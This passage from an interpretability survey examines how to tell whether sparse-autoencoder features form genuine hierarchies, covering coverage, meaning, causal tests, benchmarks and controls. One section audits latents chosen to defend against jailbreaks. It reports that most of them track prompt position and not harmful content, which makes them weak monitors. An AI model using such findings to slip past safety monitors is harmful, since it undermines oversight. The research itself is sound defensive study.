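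Most of the damage also came from latents whose meaning is hard to state. A language model wrote a short description of each of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and rated its confidence. Nineteen had low-confidence descriptions or seemed to be artefacts. Many of these fire on replacement characters (the symbols that stand in for unreadable text), fragments of Chinese or Japanese characters, or HTML separators. Removing these 19 raised the error by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which include latents for word endings and connectives, raised it by 0.001 nats, indistinguishable from zero.

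"Hard to interpret" may be too strong for some of the 19. A second language model, given only each latent's top tokens and the outputs that the latent promotes, confidently described one of them as a detector for encoding errors. But it's unclear what it would mean for such a latent to be a broad category. Among the carriers whose generality one can judge by meaning, the study found no measurable harm.

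The SAEs may cause some of the harm, through the cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan found in models with extremely large activations. Pythia-160M has such activations. In layer 5 at the end of training, the largest single value was 290, while the average length of the activation vector was 17.8. Nobody has checked whether this affects the carriers.

None of these ablations tests whether a parent's children causally depend on it. A direct test would remove the layer-8 carrier and record which of its descendants in later layers change.

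### Inclusion without greater abstractness in image models

Grandien and colleagues also scored the same parent-child pairs in several ways, using SAEs for image models. Besides coverage, they estimated each latent's specificity by averaging the similarity between the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. A latent for "animal" fires on more varied images than one for "tabby cat", so a parent should have a lower average similarity than its child. They checked this on ImageNet's class hierarchy, in which people had already decided which categories contain others. The parent had the lower average in 94% of pairs, versus 50% expected by chance.

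Some SAEs did worse. In the H-SAE, where a child can fire only if its parent does, almost no parents had a lower average than their children, so by this measure nearly all of them were more specific than the latents they contained. A Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries did about as well as chance, even though its pairs had passed a coverage threshold of 90%. Standard SAEs did much better, which suggests that high coverage often comes with greater breadth when the design doesn't force high coverage.

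The H-SAE result needs some care because Grandien and colleagues found that many of the model's child latents had no clear meaning, and that the images activating some of them most strongly had nothing obvious in common. Such a latent has a low average similarity and so counts as very abstract, although it doesn't represent a broad category. The check on ImageNet could not reveal this weakness because ImageNet's categories are all coherent. The score is informative only for latents that represent something recognisable.

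One of their examples shows more clearly how inclusion can differ from meaning. In another type of Matryoshka SAE, the firing set of a "pool" latent contains those of latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiards tables belong to no common category except things that people call "pool". The image model, CLIP, learned from images paired with text, so the shared word probably led it to group these scenes.

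### Is one criterion basic?

We could resolve these conflicts by treating one criterion as the real one and the others as clues to it. Meaning is a good candidate, since people usually have it in mind when they call "punctuation mark" more general than "comma". It also explains why "formal register" is a false parent. But ranking features by meaning requires reliable descriptions, which about a third of the carriers in Pythia-160M lacked, and the ranking wouldn't show how the network computes anything.

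Inclusion can be tested without descriptions, so Stecher and colleagues built their graph on it. Cao and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient, so they add their condition on decoder directions. For latents, however, inclusion isn't strictly necessary, because absorption can reduce a true parent's coverage to zero.

Causal dependence is arguably the best of the four criteria for describing what the network does. But treating it as the only real hierarchy means accepting that "comma" is below "punctuation mark" in the OR circuit and above it in the AND circuit, which is reasonable as a description of computation but odd as a description of generality.

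### How much of the disagreement is noise

The criteria may also disagree because researchers are measuring a single underlying hierarchy badly. This is partly right for inclusion and meaning. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that some parents lost to feature splitting should return if the dictionary keeps growing. They assume that a model builds each activation from a fixed set of basic features, only a few of which are present at a time. They prove that, with a suitable level of sparsity, larger SAEs recover more and more of these features, starting with the most common. A version of the proof covers hierarchies in which a parent is present whenever its child is.

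They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in all five larger SAEs. For features at every level of the hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery was best at one of the two largest SAE sizes. Recovery of a parent feature sometimes fell as the SAE grew and then rose again.

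So a missing parent in a medium-sized SAE may be a measurement error that a larger one would correct, at least in these models. But a better SAE would not remove "formal register" as a parent of "comma", because in the invented example both features are real and all the numbers, including the 96% coverage, are exact. The criteria still disagree there, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

We can also calculate how much noise the argument would need. If two measures track the same quantity and differ only by random error, the correlation between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with itself when repeated. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between context reach and robustness to paraphrasing. These are only stand-ins for depth and meaning, but people use both as signs that a feature is high-level.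 In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, a similar model, the reliability of context reach was about 0.76. For the two measures to be tracking the same thing, the reliability of the paraphrase test would have to be only $0.27^2 / 0.76 \approx 0.10$, which means its results would barely correlate from one run to the next.

Context reach correlated more strongly with how easily inserted words trigger a latent, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.46. If the two measured the same property, even the strongest of these correlations would require the insertion test to have a reliability of about 0.28. The two measures more likely overlap than measure the same property.

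### Different questions about the same feature

The remaining reply is that the criteria measure different things. Hoang and colleagues similarly recommend asking separately what a single latent detects, whether it matters causally, and how its effects vary between contexts.

A safety experiment by Lin and colleagues shows why the separation matters, because the latents with the largest effect on a high-level behaviour were among the simplest in what they detect. They examined 25 latents that other researchers' method had selected as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal of harmful requests. Of the 25, 21 fired almost only at the first position of an unwrapped request and had a context reach of zero. The other four responded to content. Without intervention, the model resisted 51.1% of attacks of a type not used to select the latents. Steering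 with the 21 positional latents raised this to 91.1%, while steering with the other four left it at 50.4%. A random direction of the same strength as the positional one reached 63.0%, so part of the gain did not depend on these particular latents.

This reply fits the evidence best. It explains the disagreements in the exact example, which are hard to explain with the other two replies, and it allows the criteria to agree on average, as coverage and the direction test of Cao and colleagues generally did.

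Disagreement among the four criteria makes hierarchies easier to defend than they should be, because a researcher whose latents fail one test can usually find another that they pass. Grandien and colleagues limit this freedom by ordering the tests. Scores for abstractness are worth trusting only if the latents represent something coherent, and scores for how parents and children fire together are worth trusting only if the parents are already known to be more abstract than their children. The H-SAE passes the test of firing together because it has perfect coverage by design. But it fails the coherence test, since many of its children are meaningless, and it also fails the abstractness test.

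## Which criterion each claim about hierarchy needs

A researcher who decides in advance which criterion a claim needs can't switch to another when the latents fail. Five claims about hierarchy are common:

| Claim | What it needs | What researchers often offer instead | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents a taxonomy | Semantic generality, and signs that the model treats real categories differently from arbitrary ones | Right angles between concept vectors, or high coverage | Arbitrary word lists pass too |
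| A larger dictionary reveals sub-concepts | Inclusion of firing sets across the two dictionaries, and narrower meanings | Several new latents that resemble one old latent | Copies count as sub-concepts |
| Deep layers hold abstract features | Computational depth, and a separate measure of abstraction | Layer numbers and written descriptions | A simple feature counts as abstract because of where it was found |
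| High-level features are built from low-level ones | Causal dependence between the features | Layer order, coverage or a successful probe | Correlated features count as ingredients |
| A general feature can monitor or steer a class of behaviour | For monitoring, firing on the whole class and little else; for steering, reliable effects across contexts | A description, or one successful intervention | A useful latent gets credit for a concept it doesn't represent |

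### A taxonomy in the model

Right angles between concept vectors are weak evidence of a taxonomy. When Golechha and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' method to emotion words, the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, much like the vectors in an animal hierarchy, even though joy is not a kind of sadness. If anything, the two are opposites, so one might expect their vectors to point in opposite directions.

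The coarse-to-fine components that Nava and Wyart found appear with and without whitening, so Golechha and colleagues' objection to whitening doesn't apply to them. But word co-occurrence can produce the same components, so they support only the claim that a model arranges words much as a taxonomy does. A stronger claim needs an intervention, such as changing the "animal" direction and checking whether the model's answers change for sparrows, trout and dogs alike.

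### Sub-concepts in a larger dictionary

When one latent in a small dictionary resembles several in a larger one, the new latents may be sub-concepts or copies. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features, so sub-concepts and copies could be told apart. In 5 of 20 SAEs with 512 latents, at least two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the same true feature. This never happened with 256 latents.

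Two latents along one direction are copies, because every feature in the data has its own direction, including the narrower ones. Without the true features to compare against, the copies would look like feature splitting.

Comparing the latents' directions may not reveal whether an old latent has split into sub-concepts. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the same feature, their similarity to each other is at least 0.80. A child latent that has fully absorbed its parent has a similarity of about 0.71 with the parent's direction, which is not much lower. Comparing firing sets is more informative. Sub-concepts should each fire on a different part of the old latent's firing set, and a person should be able to say what distinguishes them.

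### Abstract features in deep layers

A claim that relates depth to abstraction needs separate measures of the two, and layer number is a poor substitute for either. For example, Lin and colleagues found two latents for conditional language and uncertainty in Gemma 2 2B that are in the same layer and have almost the same description, but differ greatly in context reach.

To support the claim, a researcher would have to estimate how many steps produce each of many features, then score the same features for abstraction using paraphrases or human ratings. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that middle layers hold more context-dependent features than early ones, because average context reach rises through the first half of several models.

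### High-level features built from low-level ones

The interventions by Sakata and colleagues come close to testing the claim that a model infers that Hank Aaron was an athlete from the fact that he was a baseball player. They could make Llama 3.1 8B identify Aaron as a soccer player instead. The same kind of edit failed to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player, and it still called him a basketball player.

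The successful edit shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that "athlete" depends on "baseball player", because Sakata and colleagues edited the name's vector at every layer and measured only the predicted words. A direct test would remove the "baseball player" direction in one layer and measure "athlete" in later ones. If "athlete" weakened more than it did after removing a random direction of equal strength, the model would probably be using "baseball player" to compute "athlete". If "athlete" didn't change, the model might recognise athletes directly from their names, or another part of the model might have compensated for the removal.

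### Monitoring and steering a class of behaviour

A monitor for harmful requests has to fire on nearly all of them, including disguised ones, and rarely on anything else. Steering doesn't require this, because amplifying a latent may make a model refuse harmful requests even if the latent never fires on them.

Of the 25 jailbreak-defence latents that Lin and colleagues audited, 21 respond to position rather than content. The selection method compares a model's activations on plain harmful requests with those on the same requests wrapped in disguising text, and keeps the latents that change most. The disguise moves the request away from the start of the prompt, so a latent that responds only to the first position changes a lot, whatever the request is about.

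The full steering results also cover plain requests and a stronger random direction. The table gives the share of 404 harmful requests that the model resisted:

| Steering | Disguised requests | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 latents | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| The 21 positional latents | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| The 4 content latents | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| Random direction, as strong as the positional group | 63.0% | 94.3% |
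| Random direction, as strong as all 25 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

The positional latents, which gave nearly all the benefit, also made the model somewhat worse at resisting plain requests. A random direction, applied at the strength used for all 25 latents, produced 26 of the 38 points gained.

The positional latents would be nearly useless as a monitor, because they don't fire on the request once it is disguised and would presumably fire at the start of a harmless request too. Someone who saw only the rise from 51.1% to 91.1% might conclude that steering had strengthened a general feature for harmful intent.

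Hoang and colleagues found that a latent's effects can vary with the prompt, so one success is not enough even for a claim about steering. A claim about a whole class of behaviour needs tests on many kinds of prompt, including some not used to choose the latents.

### Steering for mathematics

Lin and colleagues also tested whether latents with high context reach are especially useful for reasoning. In the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they slightly amplified the 20% of latents in layer 19 with the highest reach and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, averaged over four attempts. For comparison, they amplified the 20% with the lowest reach, a random 20%, and a single latent that another method had chosen because it fires on words typical of reasoning.

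| Amplified latents | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | – |
| Highest reach | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Lowest reach | 90.3% | 3.8 |
| Random | 90.1% | 3.6 |
| Single reasoning latent | 90.4% | 3.9 |

Most of the gain came from amplifying any fifth of the dictionary. The high-reach group beat the random one by only 1.0 point (90% confidence interval 0.0 to 2.1). In the same model, the random group did best on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects. It scored 60.8%, compared with 56.7% for the high-reach group, 53.3% for the unsteered model and 52.5% for the low-reach group, but this test used only 120 questions.

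Lin and colleagues report that both selected groups fell below the baseline in other models. Their detailed results support this for Gemma 2 9B, where steering in layer 20 lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 44.0% to 42.4% with high-reach latents and to 38.8% with low-reach ones. But the differences were smaller in Qwen3 8B, where both groups stayed within 1.2 points of the unsteered 75.2%. The only model that clearly gained was also the only one whose unsteered output sometimes breaks down, so amplification may have helped mainly by preventing breakdowns.

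In both experiments, then, a latent's usefulness for control didn't show how abstract it was.

### Shuffled parents and matched firing rates

Any hierarchy score needs a comparison with features that have no hierarchy. One way to get it is to shuffle the parents and rerun the analysis. Nava and Wyart shuffled their 15-word trees in two ways. The global shuffle fills the tree with vectors from the whole vocabulary, so the vector for "invoice" might replace the one for "bird". The within-tree shuffle only rearranges the tree's own 15 vectors, so "animal" might end up below "owl".

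A tree that scores better than the global shuffle contains words that belong together. Only the within-tree shuffle tests whether those words are in the right places in the tree, so a claim about generality needs that test.

Random words can serve as a baseline for single concepts. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in a model's activations, includes a set of unrelated random nouns. In Gemma 3 27B, some real concepts scored lower than the random nouns. Either the methods missed these concepts or the model doesn't represent them in the simple shapes that the methods look for.

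A latent that fires often will cover many others by chance, so shuffling parents tests coverage only if the shuffled parents fire about as often as the real one. The invented "formal register" feature, for example, fires on 60% of tokens and covers 96% of commas, so it should be compared with other latents that fire on about 60% of tokens. If many of them also cover over 90% of commas, the 96% is little evidence of a link between commas and formal register in particular. If few do, the association is real, though it may still not be taxonomic.

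Ablations also need matched controls. Hoang and colleagues compared each set of latents with 20 random sets of the same size whose latents fired about as often and as strongly. In a standard SAE, ablating five latents selected for a copying task lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 95.7%. Ablating the matched sets lowered it to 98.3% on average, so about 1.7 of the 4.3 points lost would be expected from ablating any five comparably active latents.

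Plascencia's artificial data doesn't control for how often features fire. The child in a nested pair fires on 1 input in 1,024, while features outside the pairs fire on 1 in 32, so adding nested pairs also adds rare features. Nesting made little difference to how well the SAEs recovered the features. If it had made recovery worse, it would have been unclear whether hierarchy or rarity was the cause. Plascencia recommends a version with matched frequencies.

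### Changing the threshold, the texts and the dictionary

A result may also depend on one arbitrary setting. In one of Plascencia's experiments, an average of 23 of the 256 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced that average to about one. In another experiment, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%. The same method could therefore look mediocre or very poor if a paper reported only one threshold and one dictionary size.

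The choice of texts can affect feature rankings more in some layers than in others. Lin and colleagues ranked features in Gemma 2 2B by context reach on different kinds of text, and the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 in layer 5 to 0.72 in layer 20. A comparison of early and late layers on a single collection of texts is therefore less reliable for the late layers.

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis at coverage thresholds of, say, 80%, 90% and 95%, on at least two unrelated text collections and with several dictionary sizes. Links that persist are more likely to reflect the model. A link that disappears is not necessarily false, because absorption can remove a true parent from some of the dictionaries.

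### How SynthSAEBench builds a known hierarchy

In a real language model, nobody has a complete list of the true features, so it's hard to tell whether a missing parent is the model's doing or the SAE's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this by generating activations from features they choose themselves. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, each with a random direction $d_i$. For each artificial activation, they decide which features fire, draw a strength $c_i$ for each, and add everything up:

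$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Some features fire on up to 40% of inputs and others on as few as 0.05%, and weak random correlations make some features tend to fire together.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. That makes $128 \times (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10{,}880$ features, and the other 5,504 aren't in any tree. A child can fire only when its parent does, the same rule as the Tree SAE's gate. At most one child of each parent can fire at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child also fires more strongly when its parent does.

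This rule would make children rarer than intended, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compensate in advance. If a parent fires on 10% of inputs and its child should fire on 2%, they first draw the child on 20% of inputs, and the rule then removes nine tenths of those firings. (A further correction allows for competition between siblings.)

Five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, were trained on this data, and every latent was compared with the true feature closest to it in direction. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score that peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate fully. This favours a probe over a latent for monitoring a behaviour with plenty of labelled examples.

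Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of whether an SAE recovered the right features. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved further while their feature recovery got worse. Matryoshka SAEs also performed best on deeper trees with six levels and two children per parent.

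Plascencia found a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. The 200 SAEs in the main experiment reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256 features. Neither did any of another 3,300 trained with a faster procedure. None had a latent that merged two features by Plascencia's definition, although Chanin and colleagues had seen parent and child merge in their four-feature experiment. The two studies differ in how many features they use, how tightly those features are packed and how success is defined, so a result from one artificial dataset may not hold in another.

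### What the synthetic rule assumes

In SynthSAEBench, every parent feature is built to fire whenever its child fires. The parent also fires at least as often as the child, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign more frequent features to higher places in each tree. The benchmark is built on the assumption that inclusion is the right criterion, so it can't test that assumption.

The rule also doesn't depend on meaning, and would work just as well if the parent were "formal register" and the child "comma". It doesn't represent an order of computation either. The program that generates the data checks the parent first, but a real network might compute a broad feature from its narrow ones, as the OR circuit does. Every child in the data also has only one parent, whereas WordNet puts "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal".

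Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test. If an SAE can't recover features that are directions with nested firing sets, it is unlikely to recover features in a language model, where they may not be directions and their firing sets may not be nested. Passing would show that an SAE can find such a hierarchy if one exists, but not that a language model has one.

The benchmark also scores latents one at a time and doesn't check the links between them, which can be wrong even when the latents are fairly good. Suppose a parent latent catches 88% of its feature's firings and misses the rest at random. Its measured coverage of a perfect child latent is then about 88%, which fails a 90% threshold even though the true coverage is 100%. Since the true trees are available, researchers could use the same data to count how many real links a method finds and how many false ones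 it adds.

Synthetic data can be used to test measures, not only SAEs. Houghton and colleagues tested their method of splitting a word's vector into parts for the word, its grammatical class and the combination of the two. They built artificial vectors with known parts, in some cases making the class part overlap the word part by a chosen amount, and ran the analysis 252,000 times. The method recovered the overlap they had added, and when they had added none, it found only as much as chance would produce. Measures of coverage and context reach could be tested the same way, using synthetic features whose breadth and depth vary independently.
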